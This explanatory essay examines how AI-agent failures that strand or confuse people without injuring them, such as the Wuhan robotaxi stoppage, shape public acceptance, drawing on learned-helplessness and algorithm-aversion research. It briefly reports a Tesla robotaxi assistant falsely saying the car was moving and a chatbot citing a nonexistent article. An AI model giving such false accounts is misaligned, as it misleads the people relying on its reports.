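# How failures that strand or confuse people without injuring them shape acceptance of AI agents

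## What a helplessness failure is and what the claim says

An AI agent is an automated system that acts for or on a person, such as a robotaxi (a self-driving taxi), a voice assistant, a customer-service bot, or a chatbot or software agent that people give tasks to. All of these sometimes fail. A few failures injure someone, but many others only leave a person stuck, as when a taxi stops in traffic, a voice assistant repeatedly mishears the same request, or a company's chat window offers no way to reach an employee. The claim is that these injury-free failures turn people against AI agents more than the rare injuries do. If so, a company could bring its injury rate close to zero and still lose its customers or its permit.

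On the evening of 31 March 2026, a man surnamed Lu was riding through Wuhan, China, in a robotaxi run by Apollo Go, Baidu's ride service. The car stopped on an elevated expressway, one of more than 100 that halted in the city that night, and trucks sped past on both sides. Lu said the in-car SOS system was useless and calls from the rear-seat screen cut off by themselves, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. After about 30 minutes, an automated voice in the car blamed a "network issue", according to Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Lu finally got through on a separate hotline and was told a specialist would come. He waited nearly an hour, but nobody came. He called the police, who arrived with an Apollo Go driver at about 11pm and got him off the road. Police reported no injuries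 from the stoppage.

### The definition

A helplessness failure is a failure that injures no one but leaves a person unable to go on, to understand why, or to get help. Lu faced all three problems. The car would not move, and the traffic made it dangerous to get out. He had no explanation for half an hour, and then got a two-word one that gave him nothing to act on. He eventually spoke to customer service, but reached no one who could move the car or fetch him from it. The missing step was a handoff, the transfer of a stuck case from the machine to a human who can resolve it. A helplessness failure that leaves a person physically stuck, as Lu was, is a stranding.

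Often only one or two of the parts are present. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin describes a very mild case from January 2026, when he was riding in a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The car stopped behind a construction dumpster and stayed there when the light turned green. A remote agent's voice came on just after the car had started to move again, and Slotkin still does not know whether the agent or the software solved the problem. He had argued in print a month earlier that these cars save lives, but he found it hard to shake the feeling that the machine was broken.

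A year before that, a Waymo carrying a passenger named Mike Johns kept driving in circles, Fortune (2025) reported. A support agent spoke to him over the car's speakers but could do little to stop the circling, so Johns was stuck even though the car was moving the whole time.

*Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride*, by Potter, retells a milder failure that the broadcaster described in November 2026. A Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi without steering wheel or pedals, sat still around the corner from the pickup point while its onboard assistant falsely reported that the car was already moving. A Tesla representative told Clarkson to cancel and order another car. Because he had a person to ask and a way out, this was at most a helplessness failure of a few minutes.

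An injury failure physically hurts or kills someone. A wrong answer alone is neither an injury failure nor a helplessness failure. Suppose a company's chatbot quotes a customer the wrong refund. If the customer phones, reaches an employee and gets the right sum, the bot has only given a wrong answer. If the phone line leads back to the same bot, which repeats the figure without giving a reason or a way to reach an employee, the same error has led to a helplessness failure.

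The line between a stranding and an injury is less clear. Videos from Wuhan showed other vehicles rear-ending some stopped robotaxis, according to Jiemian News, although police recorded no injuries. When a car stops in a fast lane, whether the failure strands or injures people may depend on how alert the next driver is. Harm can also reach people outside the traffic jam. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) includes the complaint that driverless cars block emergency vehicles, and a delayed ambulance can seriously harm a patient without anyone counting the patient as a casualty of the car.

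The stuck person doesn't have to be a customer, either. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who waited 50 minutes at an intersection behind two Waymos before she called the police. She hadn't booked a ride, and there was no driver to talk to.

Official incident records only partly cover helplessness failures. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sorts AI incidents by the harm they do: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, or damage to property. The OECD's incident monitor listed the Wuhan stoppage under the title *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* (2026), and the entry gives disruption to the city as the reason for listing it. By that reasoning, the event qualifies because the road was blocked, and a passenger's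 two hours alone on an expressway do not clearly add to the case.

California has gone further. *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, requires companies that run driverless cars to report "vehicle immobilizations" separately from collisions, monthly during driverless testing and quarterly once the cars are in commercial use. This will give a public count of stopped cars beside the count of crashes, but it won't show how the people in or behind those cars fared.

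### Acceptance and the three ways of losing it

Acceptance is willingness to use a system, to let it operate nearby, or to license it. Rejection is the loss of acceptance, and it happens when users quit, non-users refuse to try the system, or authorities restrict it.

Users who quit are hard to observe because people seldom announce that they have stopped booking rides, but complaints are an early sign. Lambert's *Tesla 'Robotaxi' sold a 66-minute 2.3-mile ride* (August 2026) reported a run of botched pickups and drop-offs in Texas, including a rider whom the service left three miles from his destination. Lambert found that the loudest complaints now came from Tesla ambassadors and repeat owners, who had started out well disposed. Some of these riders probably kept riding despite their complaints.

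Non-users far outnumber users, at least for robotaxis. *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026, in which 93% had not ridden in one. Seventy-one percent said they would be not too or not at all comfortable doing so, including 43% who chose "not at all". Among people who had ridden, 40% were extremely or very comfortable with the idea, against 5% of those who had not. Riding may reassure people, but those who rode were also likely more comfortable to begin with, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations. Most Americans form their view of robotaxis without having ridden in one, so what they hear about other people's rides matters a lot.

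Gizmodo's *What Happens When Your Robotaxi Glitches?* (2026) gives a small example of how that works. Its writer knew of a Waymo passenger who had gotten stuck nearby the year before, and had found the story "sort of whimsical". After the news from Wuhan, the writer added getting stuck in a robotaxi to their list of fears.

Authorities can restrict a system by degrees. China stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles after the Wuhan stoppage (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026), then resumed in some cities (AutoTechInsight, *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*). Under rules from April 2026, California can cap a company's fleet size or limit where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, without withdrawing its permit (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement,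 Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

Research on wind farms and other energy projects offers a precedent for dividing acceptance this way. Wüstenhagen, Wolsink and Bürer's *Social Acceptance of Renewable Energy Innovation* (2007) distinguishes market, community and socio-political acceptance. These categories match the three forms of rejection only loosely. Quitting and refusing to try are both losses of market acceptance, while a resident who wants the cars off the street is withdrawing community acceptance and will usually need an authority to remove them. The precedent is useful mainly as a warning that one form of rejection can occur without the others. A service can keep its riders while angering neighbours, and a regulator may listen to the neighbours.

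### Two versions of the claim

The claim that strandings hurt acceptance more than injuries do can mean two things, and people who argue about it do not always notice which one they mean.

The per-event version of the claim is that one stranding reduces goodwill more than one injury does. This is a strong claim and seems odd, since it would mean that people mind a long wait in a stopped car more than a broken leg. The total version is that strandings reduce goodwill more overall because they are far more common, even if each one reduces it much less. The total version can be true even if the per-event version is false, but the reverse is possible only if strandings are rarer than injuries, which nobody suggests.

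A simple formula keeps the two apart:

acceptance lost = number of events × people each event reaches × loss per person

An event reaches both the people who were there and those who heard about it. The loss per person is measured in points on some scale of willingness to use or tolerate the system. Suppose a company has one injury crash in a year, and 100,000 people hear about it in the news and lose 1 point each. In the same year, the company has 1,000 strandings with 2 riders in each car, and each rider loses 20 points.

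| Invented example | Events | People each event reaches | Loss per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crash, in the news | 1 | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Strandings, riders only | 1,000 | 2 | 20 | 40,000 |
| One of those strandings, in the news | 1 | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |

If no stranding makes the news, the injury crash does two and a half times as much damage as all the strandings combined. If one does, the strandings total 140,000 points and do more damage than the crash. The per-event version of the claim is false in both cases, because the crash does 100,000 points of damage and the average stranding does 40 without the news story or 140 with it. With these numbers, the total version becomes true once more than about 6 in every 10,000 strandings reach a mass audience. Without any publicity, the strandings would do more damage than the company's one crash only if there were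 more than 2,500 of them a year.

So publicity decides which failure becomes the example, and publicity does not follow severity closely. Slotkin describes the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when Waymos stopped at dark intersections because they sent more requests for confirmation than the remote staff could handle. No car crashed and nobody was hurt, yet local news covered it, while the roughly 115 Americans who die on an average day in crashes with human drivers went unmentioned. But those deaths did not result from an AI agent's failure, and a robotaxi that killed a pedestrian would have made the news too. The comparison shows that an injury-free failure can reach a large audience, but not whether that audience is as large as an injury would draw.

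Fleet growth alone need not change the ranking. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects each tenfold increase in fleet size to turn oddities into regular problems. That means more strandings, but if injuries rise at the same rate, the ratio between the two stays the same. The ratio shifts toward strandings if one fault can stop many cars at once.

The formula also adds up losses as if each were separate, although a person who has already given up on robotaxis has little confidence left to lose when they read a tenth story. It ignores the ordinary good rides that may win people over and the possibility that goodwill recovers. And it treats the loss per person as a known number, when people who live through a rare failure may weigh it very differently from people who read about it, which psychologists call the description–experience gap. Surveys give only a rough idea of that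 loss. In JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), US consumers' confidence in self-driving vehicles scored 39 on a 100-point index, the same as in 2024. The market-research firm ran the survey in April 2026, after both the San Francisco and the Wuhan stoppages, so neither seems to have moved American opinion much overall, though good news elsewhere could have offset a drop.

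### Who argues for it and who against

Phil Koopman, a safety engineer with almost 30 years in the field, comes closest to making the case. He calls incidents less graphic than a fatal crash "every bit as important" to fitting the technology into society, which is a weaker claim than calling them more important. In *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, Yoshida and Koopman write that public acceptance depends on more than collision rates, citing city-wide strandings and an hour-long wait for rescue from a few inches of flood water. Neither essay quantifies the loss of acceptance.

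On the other side, personal safety was the leading concern about self-driving vehicles in JD Power's survey of 2,898 vehicle owners, at 60%, though the handling of emergencies followed at 58% and could include being stuck as well as being hurt. A commenter on Koopman's essay objected that human drivers also cause plenty of disruption that doesn't show up as deaths, so a fair comparison has to include that as well as the robotaxis' stoppages. Slotkin grants that stoppages reduce trust but thinks the public misreads them. He quotes Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety science, who says the blackout "isn't a performance problem; it's an interpretation problem."

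In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars hit a woman and dragged her about 20 feet, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *A robotaxi, a collision, and the bumpy road to an AI future*. In this case, the rejection followed a single injury. The state also accused Cruise of failing to disclose the dragging, which Cruise denied, so it is hard to say how much of the penalty was for the injury itself.

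## How losing control leads people to give up, and what restores control

Riders and customers who give up on an AI agent usually don't say when or why, so researchers have to infer their reasons from experiments. The best-known explanation of why people stop trying is learned helplessness, the idea that people and animals may stop acting after bad events they could not influence, even when acting would help. It comes from experiments on dogs in the 1960s, and the psychologists who proposed it have since revised it twice. Almost none of this research involved machines that act for people, so it is unclear whether learned helplessness describes a passenger in a stopped car.

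### Shocks that dogs could and could not stop

Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, tested whether dogs stop trying because of pain or because they have no control over it. They split 24 dogs into three groups of eight. Dogs in the escape group hung in a harness and received 64 electric shocks to the hind feet, about 90 seconds apart. A dog could end a shock by pressing a panel beside its head, and all eight learned to do so (Seligman and Maier had dropped two others that did not). Dogs in the yoked group got 64 shocks of matching length, but pressing the panel had no effect. The third group got no shocks at this stage.

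A day later, each dog went into a box with a shoulder-high barrier across the middle. The lights dimmed, and ten seconds later the floor gave a shock that the dog could avoid or end by jumping the barrier. Six of the eight yoked dogs failed to escape on at least nine of their ten trials. No dog in the escape group and only one unshocked dog did that badly. The escape and yoked dogs had received the same amount of shock, so pain alone could not explain the difference. Seven days later, Seligman and Maier retested those six yoked dogs, and five failed on every trial.

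In the harness, the yoked dogs pressed their panels at first but typically stopped after about 30 shocks. In the box, they occasionally jumped the barrier and ended the shock, then went back to enduring it on later trials. Seligman and Maier concluded that these dogs had learned that a shock ends regardless of what a dog does. This was true in the harness, and the dogs kept expecting it in the box, even though jumping the barrier there ended the shock.

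Control in this sense has an exact definition, which Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, explain in terms of two probabilities:

control = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

A person or animal has no control over an outcome if no available action changes its probability. Suppose 100 passengers in stopped robotaxis press the help button, 100 others don't, and 30 cars in each group move within ten minutes. The button gives no control, even though 30 people pressed it and then saw their car go. If 80 cars in the first group had moved, the button would have raised the chance of moving by 50 percentage points. A single passenger can't easily tell these cases apart. Slotkin, whose Waymo moved off just before a remote agent spoke, never found out whether the agent had done anything.

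Seligman and Maier also found that earlier control over shocks could protect dogs from the effects of inescapable ones. In a further experiment, nine dogs learned to end shocks by jumping the barrier in the box before they received inescapable shocks in the harness. They later escaped about as well as dogs that had never had inescapable shocks, and while in the harness they pressed the useless panels more than dogs without this training. Nine other dogs spent the same time in the box beforehand, but jumping did not end their shocks. They got no protection, so the benefit came from having had control, not from familiarity with the box.

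Dogs that had already given up could also recover. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) repeatedly forced such dogs to make the response that ended the shock, which led the dogs to escape more often.

### How people explain the failure

Experiments on people followed in the 1970s, using loud noise instead of shocks. *Learned Helplessness in Humans* (Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale, 1978) describes one by the psychologist Donald Hiroto. Some student volunteers could stop a noise by pushing a button four times, others heard noise that stopped regardless of what they did, and the rest heard none. In a second task, all of them could turn off the noise by moving a lever from one side to the other. Students who had controlled the noise or heard none quickly learned to do this, but the typical student who had been unable to control it sat and listened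 to the noise.

People can give up after repeated failure even when it causes no physical discomfort. In Hiroto and Seligman (1975), students who were given unsolvable problems later had trouble both escaping noise and solving anagrams. This finding is relevant to AI agents because a voice assistant that mishears the same request five times is more like an unsolvable problem than an electric shock.

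By 1978 Abramson and colleagues thought the original theory of helplessness had two gaps. It did not separate problems that nobody can solve from problems that other people can solve but this person cannot. It also did not explain when helplessness spreads to the rest of a person's life rather than staying with one task, or when it lasts for years rather than minutes. They proposed that people who find that nothing they do works ask themselves why, that their explanation shapes what they expect next time, and that this expectation determines whether they try.

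Abramson and colleagues classified explanations for failure in three ways. An explanation is internal if other people in the same position would have managed, and external if they would have failed too. It is stable if the cause will still be there next time, and unstable if the cause may be gone. It is global if the cause affects many kinds of situation, and specific if it affects only the current one. The table applies these distinctions to invented explanations that a passenger might give when a robotaxi has stopped for two hours.

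| The passenger's explanation | Type | What the passenger would expect |
|---|---|---|
| "The network went down tonight." | external, unstable, specific | The next ride will probably be fine |
| "This company's cars are always getting stuck." | external, stable, specific | Avoid this company, though a rival may be all right |
| "No company helps you when its machines fail." | external, stable, global | Avoid AI agents of every kind |
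| "I'm hopeless with these systems." | internal, stable, global | Avoid them all, and feel worse about oneself |

The same two hours in the car could therefore leave a customer annoyed with the company for an evening or put them off the whole industry, depending on how they explain the failure. Abramson and colleagues used this idea to explain why experimenters can undo the harm by telling volunteers afterwards that the problem had no solution. The volunteers stop thinking "I'm stupid" and start thinking that psychologists set nasty problems, a belief that has no bearing on life outside the laboratory.

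Apollo Go's automated voice blamed a "network issue", which is an explanation from the top row of the table. According to the theory, this was the right kind of explanation to give Lu, because the fault was temporary and not his. But Abramson and colleagues add that new evidence can change what a person expects, and for the rest of the evening Lu kept seeing evidence that no one would come.

### Passivity as the default

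Maier and Seligman turned the theory around in 2016. They now hold that passivity is the normal reaction to a long bad experience and that control is what an animal learns. Baratta and colleagues explain why they changed their minds. The passivity after inescapable shock usually wore off in two or three days, which is odd if the animals had learned a lasting lesson. (The 1967 dogs that still failed after a week had already failed in the box once, and Seligman and Maier suspected that this had prolonged the effect.)

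The other reason came from Maier's laboratory, which studied the brains of rats in pairs. One rat could stop a shock to its tail by turning a wheel, while its partner received the same shock but had a wheel that did nothing. In the partner, the shocks strongly activated serotonin-releasing cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small cluster of neurons in the brainstem, and this activity left the rat passive and fearful. Blocking the activity prevented the passivity, and triggering it with drugs made rats passive without any shocks. In the rats with a working wheel, the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, detected the control and quieted the brainstem cells. It also responded differently to later bad events, which protected the rats from their effects.

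The original theory implies that a company could prevent helplessness by sparing people any failure they cannot influence. The revised theory implies that people learn nothing about control when everything runs smoothly, because they never have to get out of trouble. If this applies to robotaxis, a passenger who has once pressed the help button and got help may cope better with a serious stoppage than one who has had a hundred perfect rides. This is a guess based on animal research, most of it on male rats.

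The human evidence is thinner. In *The Protective Effects of Perceived Control During Repeated Exposure to Aversive Stimuli* (2021), people who repeatedly faced tones they could not control then made less effort to avoid a new unpleasant one. When the same people got control in another new situation, they began avoiding again, which fits the revised theory. However, their behaviour during the uncontrollable phase did not differ significantly between unpleasant and neutral tones, so the experiment provides little evidence about how bad an event has to be to have this effect.

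Control does not remove all the effects of a bad event. Baratta and colleagues note that shocks a rat can stop raise its stress hormones as much as shocks it cannot stop. A passenger who can summon help may be just as shaken as one who cannot, and they may differ only in whether they keep trying.

### What helpless customers do

Research on customer service treats helplessness as a feeling, not the lasting passivity that Seligman and Maier studied. *Anger, frustration, and helplessness after service failure* (Gelbrich, 2009) defines it as an emotion that follows a single bad event when a person believes that nothing can put it right. A helplessness failure is a situation, and people can be in one without feeling helpless for long. Even those who do feel helpless may not learn to give up in general.

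Gelbrich distinguished helplessness from anger, which people feel when they blame someone, and from frustration, which they feel when they blame circumstances. In an experiment, 311 German students read about a couple woken at 6am by noise in a Berlin hotel. The noise came from either kitchen staff or traffic, and the hotel either had free rooms for the next night or was full. On a seven-point scale, students reported more anger when the staff were to blame (5.00 against 3.81) and more frustration when it was traffic (5.85 against 4.77). Helplessness was 2.70 when the hotel had free rooms and 4.88 when it was full.

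Gelbrich then surveyed 525 German hotel guests about a failure they had experienced. The table shows how strongly each emotion was linked to what people said they would do or had done, where 0 means no link and values near 1 mean a very strong one.

| Link | Students, very helpless | Students, less helpless | Guests, very helpless | Guests, less helpless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger → running the hotel down to other people | .68 | .24 | .55 | .21 |
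| Anger → complaining to the hotel to punish it | .11 | .72 | .19 | .62 |
| Frustration → seeking comfort from other people | .63 | .12 | .60 | .25 |
| Frustration → complaining to the hotel to solve the problem | .13 | .64 | .10 | .81 |

Angry or frustrated people complained to the hotel if they felt they could still change something, and to their friends if they felt helpless. The pattern held in both groups, although the guests' difference in seeking comfort was only marginally significant. Helplessness alone had no reliable effect, and Gelbrich suggests that it leads people to do nothing, which may include not giving a company more business.

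A company that counts complaints would therefore miss many of the people its AI agent has left stuck, because they are the least likely to write in. If they are also angry, they are the most likely to warn others off. In the formula for lost acceptance, helplessness may leave the number of failures unchanged while raising the number of people each one reaches. Unlike someone using an AI agent, though, a hotel guest can walk down to reception. Gelbrich pointed out that with self-service machines, complaining might not be possible at all. Even customers who feel capable would then have only their friends to complain to.

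None of these measures shows whether people quit. *Beyond Just Being Dissatisfied* (Gelbrich, 2009) comes closer for self-service technology, using an experiment with 138 students and a survey of 375 mobile phone users. Anger and helplessness after a failure affected loyalty and how often people used the service, both directly and by lowering their satisfaction. Gelbrich recommended practical help for helpless customers, and practical help plus sympathy for angry ones.

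### Frustration, sensible avoidance or helplessness

Ordinary computers are a useful comparison because people keep using them despite frequent failures. Hertzum and Hornbæk (2023), in *Frustration*, asked 234 people to log every frustrating episode during one hour at their computers. On average, they lost between 11% and 20% of the hour. According to Ritzau's press release on the study, *We are wasting up to 20 per cent of our time*, participants said 84% of the episodes had happened before and 87% could happen again. In an earlier study with 21 users, Hertzum (2010), in *Frustration*, found that people spent 16% of their time trying to fix problems.

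Repeated failure alone was not enough to make these computer users give up. They probably kept going because they could usually restart, wait or find another way, and because their work often required a computer. A robotaxi passenger has less control during a failure, since only the company can move the car, but much more choice afterwards, since they can take an ordinary taxi next time.

A person who stops using an AI agent may be frustrated and come back next week. They may have correctly concluded that this agent is unreliable and found something better, which is sensible avoidance. Or they may have developed learned helplessness and will not try even an agent that would work for them. All three cases look the same in a company's user numbers.

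Distinguishing learned helplessness from sensible avoidance requires an experiment like the one on dogs. Baratta and colleagues insist that researchers compare people who do and do not have control over the same event, to separate the effect of lacking control from the effect of the event itself. For a voice assistant, researchers could pair up volunteers and make the assistant fail for both at the same moments. One partner could end each failure by typing the request, and the other would have to wait until the first had done so. Both would then get a new assistant that works well. If those who had to wait put less effort into using the new assistant, that would indicate learned helplessness. If both groups gave up on the old assistant but tried equally hard with the new one, that would be sensible avoidance.

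Neither Hertzum and Hornbæk's log nor Gelbrich's customer surveys had that design. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, a robot experiment by Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), didn't have it either, but it did follow people through repeated failures. In it, 54 people solved six picture puzzles with a robot arm that made mistakes in the second, fourth and sixth. Average trust was 6.66 out of 7 after the first, faultless puzzle and 5.69 after the first failure. It then stayed at about that level, and the number of failures had no further significant effect. Learned helplessness would more likely produce a continuing decline, or at least some sign of people giving up, but the session lasted only about half an hour, and the researchers measured trust, not effort.

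These studies show frustration and lower trust, and sensible avoidance would explain most of the quitting one would expect to follow. Whether customers quit for that reason or from learned helplessness affects how a company might win them back. People who are sensibly avoiding an unreliable agent should return once they hear that it has improved and believe it. Those who have learned helplessness may not act on the news, and may need to experience their own actions working, like the dogs that Seligman and colleagues compelled to respond.

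### Repairs that give people something to do

A repair restores control if what the person does can now change the outcome. The obvious way to do this is to put them through to an employee who can fix the problem. A smaller step is to let people adjust what a machine produces. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether this reduces people's reluctance to use an algorithm that performs at least as well as a human.

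In their first study, 288 people predicted how 20 high school students had scored on a maths test. They earned up to $5 for accuracy and could use a statistical model that they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to either use the model's predictions unchanged or not use them at all, 32% chose the model. When they could change each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions, 73% did.

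People allowed to change each of the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles changed them by only 4.71 on average. They predicted more accurately and earned more than those who could not adjust the model, because more of them relied on it. In later studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the size of the permitted change made no difference to how many people chose the model. People who could adjust it were more tolerant of its errors and more willing to keep using it.

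A little control can make people much more willing to use a system, which helps designers but also means that companies could win people over with control that hardly matters. If participants had cared mainly about correcting errors, more of them should have chosen the model when they had more room to correct it. They may instead have valued having a say. A button that lets a robotaxi passenger choose between two stopping places might make people more willing to ride, but it would not help someone whose car has stopped on an expressway. Participants in the first study also chose before they had seen the model make a mistake, so that study is better evidence on getting people to start using a model than on getting them to return after a failure.

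The robot experiment came closer to giving people back control after a failure. Tabatabaei and colleagues made the robot put a piece in the wrong place, fail to grip one, or freeze for 15 seconds while holding one. Sometimes the robot then carried on as if nothing had happened. Sometimes it apologised, said that something might have gone wrong and added, "If any fixes are needed, please make them." At other times it named the mistake, apologised and corrected it if needed.

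After a misplaced or dropped piece, people trusted the robot significantly more if it had acknowledged the mistake. It made no significant difference whether the robot fixed the problem itself or asked the person to. Before the experiment, the researchers had told participants not to touch anything while the robot was working, so when it failed in silence, they saw the mistake but did not know whether they were allowed to correct it. One said, "I was very lost and unsure whether to help or not." When the robot asked them to step in, it gave them permission. Some participants liked working on the problem together, while others thought the robot was passing its job to them.

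### Repairs that mostly soothe

The freeze was the failure most like a stranding, and acknowledging it made no reliable difference to trust. It was also the only failure in which the robot's words came without any repair, since it started moving again by itself. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that acknowledgement works best together with a remedy that the task needs. They also suggest that most people may have taken the pause for thinking time and learned from the apology that it had been a fault. The freeze lasted only fifteen seconds, compared with Lu's two hours, and participants rated it the least serious of the failures. The result therefore shows only that words made no measurable difference in a brief and harmless freeze, and they might still help someone who is really stuck.

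*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) tested which kinds of apology people prefer from a chatbot. It showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a fictional user pointed it out. The chatbot gave career advice based on a gender stereotype, cited an article that did not exist, or got the time of a reservation wrong. Participants then chose between pairs of apologies, which were of three kinds: a bare "I'm sorry", one that explained the cause, and one that expressed sympathy for the harm.

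People generally preferred the explanation. After the stereotyped advice they preferred sympathy, and after the invented article they had no clear preference. But the researchers paired every apology with the same successful correction to isolate the effect of the wording, so Alice always got what she needed. The experiment therefore shows which apologies people prefer once the chatbot has solved their problem. It doesn't show how much an apology helps someone who is still stuck. Ashktorab and colleagues compare the bare apology to the recorded message that callers hear on hold, which they think matters little more to the caller than music would.

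Gelbrich's hotel experiment does include people whose problem remained. In the scenarios given to students, the receptionist told some guests why they had ended up in a noisy room, and told others that the next morning, a Sunday, would be quieter. Explaining the cause reduced anger but did not affect helplessness, while saying what would happen next reduced helplessness. Among real guests, both effects were much stronger for those who got no compensation. For them, the link between hearing what would happen next and feeling less helpless was −.48, compared with −.06 for guests who were compensated.

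Telling the guest that tomorrow will be quieter does not let them stop the noise, so by the strict definition it gives them no control. It soothes them, and if it is true, information like this can also help people choose what to do while they can't control the machine. A passenger who hears that the car will move in five minutes can decide to stay put, and one who hears that it will take two hours can call someone.

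A promise can do harm when it turns out to be false. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which people lost more trust in a robot that promised to do better and then failed again than in one that failed without responding. In Wuhan, the hotline told Lu that a specialist was on the way. When nobody had come after nearly an hour, he called the police. That call brought someone to him, which gave him more control than anything the company had offered.

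## Whether people forgive a machine's mistake less than a person's

Whether someone who has sat in a stopped robotaxi will ride in one again depends partly on how harshly they judge a machine for failing. If people hold mistakes against machines more than against other people, a robotaxi company could lose riders over a stop that the same riders would have excused in a taxi driver. Researchers study this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to choose a human over an algorithm that performs at least as well, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Most of the algorithms in this research are statistical formulas that predict a number, which are much simpler than a robotaxi or a chatbot.

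*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) begins with the example of a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. The driver will probably shrug off the mistake, but might hesitate to trust a satnav again if it had suggested the detour.

### Betting on a formula or on a person

In three of five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people played an admissions officer at a business school. They read about past applicants, including their test scores and work experience, and predicted how successful each had been compared with classmates. In the other two, people ranked US states by how many airline passengers had departed from them in 2011, using facts such as population and the number of major airports. The researchers also built a statistical model for each task. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task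 and 90–97% larger in the airline task.

In four of the studies, the researchers randomly split participants into four groups. One group saw the model's forecasts next to the true answers, one made their own forecasts and saw how far off they were, one did both, and one did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's would decide their bonus. In the first study, the bonus was $1 for each of ten forecasts that came within 5 percentiles of the truth.

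The largest study used the airline task and had 1,036 participants. *Reproducing the original findings*, a web page that reworks the original data, reports how many people in each group bet on the model.

| What people saw before betting | People | Bet on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 267 | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 261 | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 253 | 44% |
| Both | 255 | 42% |

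With the groups combined, 57% of the people who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 43% of those who had. Seeing their own mistakes made no significant difference to what people chose, although their forecasts were off by about eight places on average and the model's by about four. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even they were less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform, though this difference was not statistically significant in the smaller airline study.

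The effect is moderate. Roughly one person in seven switched away from the model after seeing it err, and more than two in five still bet on it.

Whether people choose the model depends partly on which person it is compared with. In every study but the last, participants chose between the model and themselves, so those who rejected the model may have been overconfident or wanted their own work to count. In the last study, 354 new participants each chose between the model and a stranger from the first study, after seeing exactly what that stranger had seen. Seeing the model err still made them less willing to choose it, but overall they were more willing to choose it over the stranger than the original participants had been to choose it over themselves. The last study is closer to a robotaxi rider's choice, because the alternative is usually a driver the rider doesn't know. People who ask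 a chatbot to write a report could often write it themselves, so they are more like the participants in the other studies.

Participants began by greatly overestimating both the model and themselves. In the largest study, people who had neither seen the model's forecasts nor made their own expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to place 17. The true figures were 6 and 2. People who had watched the model lowered their estimate for it to 15, and people who had made forecasts lowered their estimate for themselves to 8. Both estimates fell by about half, yet only confidence in the model dropped significantly. Part of what Dietvorst and colleagues measured was therefore a sensible correction. The mistake came when people who now knew that the model was imperfect bet on a less accurate human instead. Most people who were equally confident in the two forecasters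 chose the human.

### Explanations for the harsher judgement

People may forgive machines less because they think machines cannot learn from their mistakes. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' research rated the human forecaster better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) tested this belief in seven studies and found that it was one reason consumers avoided algorithms that had erred. Emphasising an algorithm's ability to learn made people more willing to use it. *Preventing algorithm aversion* reports a similar result from five studies with 1,167 participants, who used an algorithm more when a label described it as learning.

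Reich and colleagues say the belief is often faulty, but it is partly reasonable for AI agents. When a robotaxi gets stuck, every other car running the same software may have the same weakness, as the Wuhan stoppage suggested, whereas a passenger whose taxi driver gets lost learns little about other drivers. An update can also fix all the cars at once, but passengers can't see that it has.

Another explanation is that people expect near-perfection from machines. Dietvorst and colleagues tested one version, that people prefer humans because they think a human is more likely to be exactly right, and the data went against it. Participants in every group thought the model was more likely than the human to be exactly right. In the largest study, even among people who thought the model would be perfect more often than they would, seeing it perform cut the share who bet on it from 63% to 55%.

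Perfectionism may work differently, by raising the standard people expect a machine to meet. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes a study in which people who heard that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal stuck with human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst interprets this to mean that people treat human judgement as the default. They ask whether the algorithm reaches a high target, when they should ask whether it beats the human they would otherwise rely on.

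Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) offered a third explanation in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, based on nine studies with 4,820 participants. They found that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning each extra unit of error bothers them less than the one before. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between forecasts that are off by 10 and 12.

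An invented formula shows how this can favour humans. Suppose that an error of size *e* feels as bad as its square root:

felt badness = √*e*

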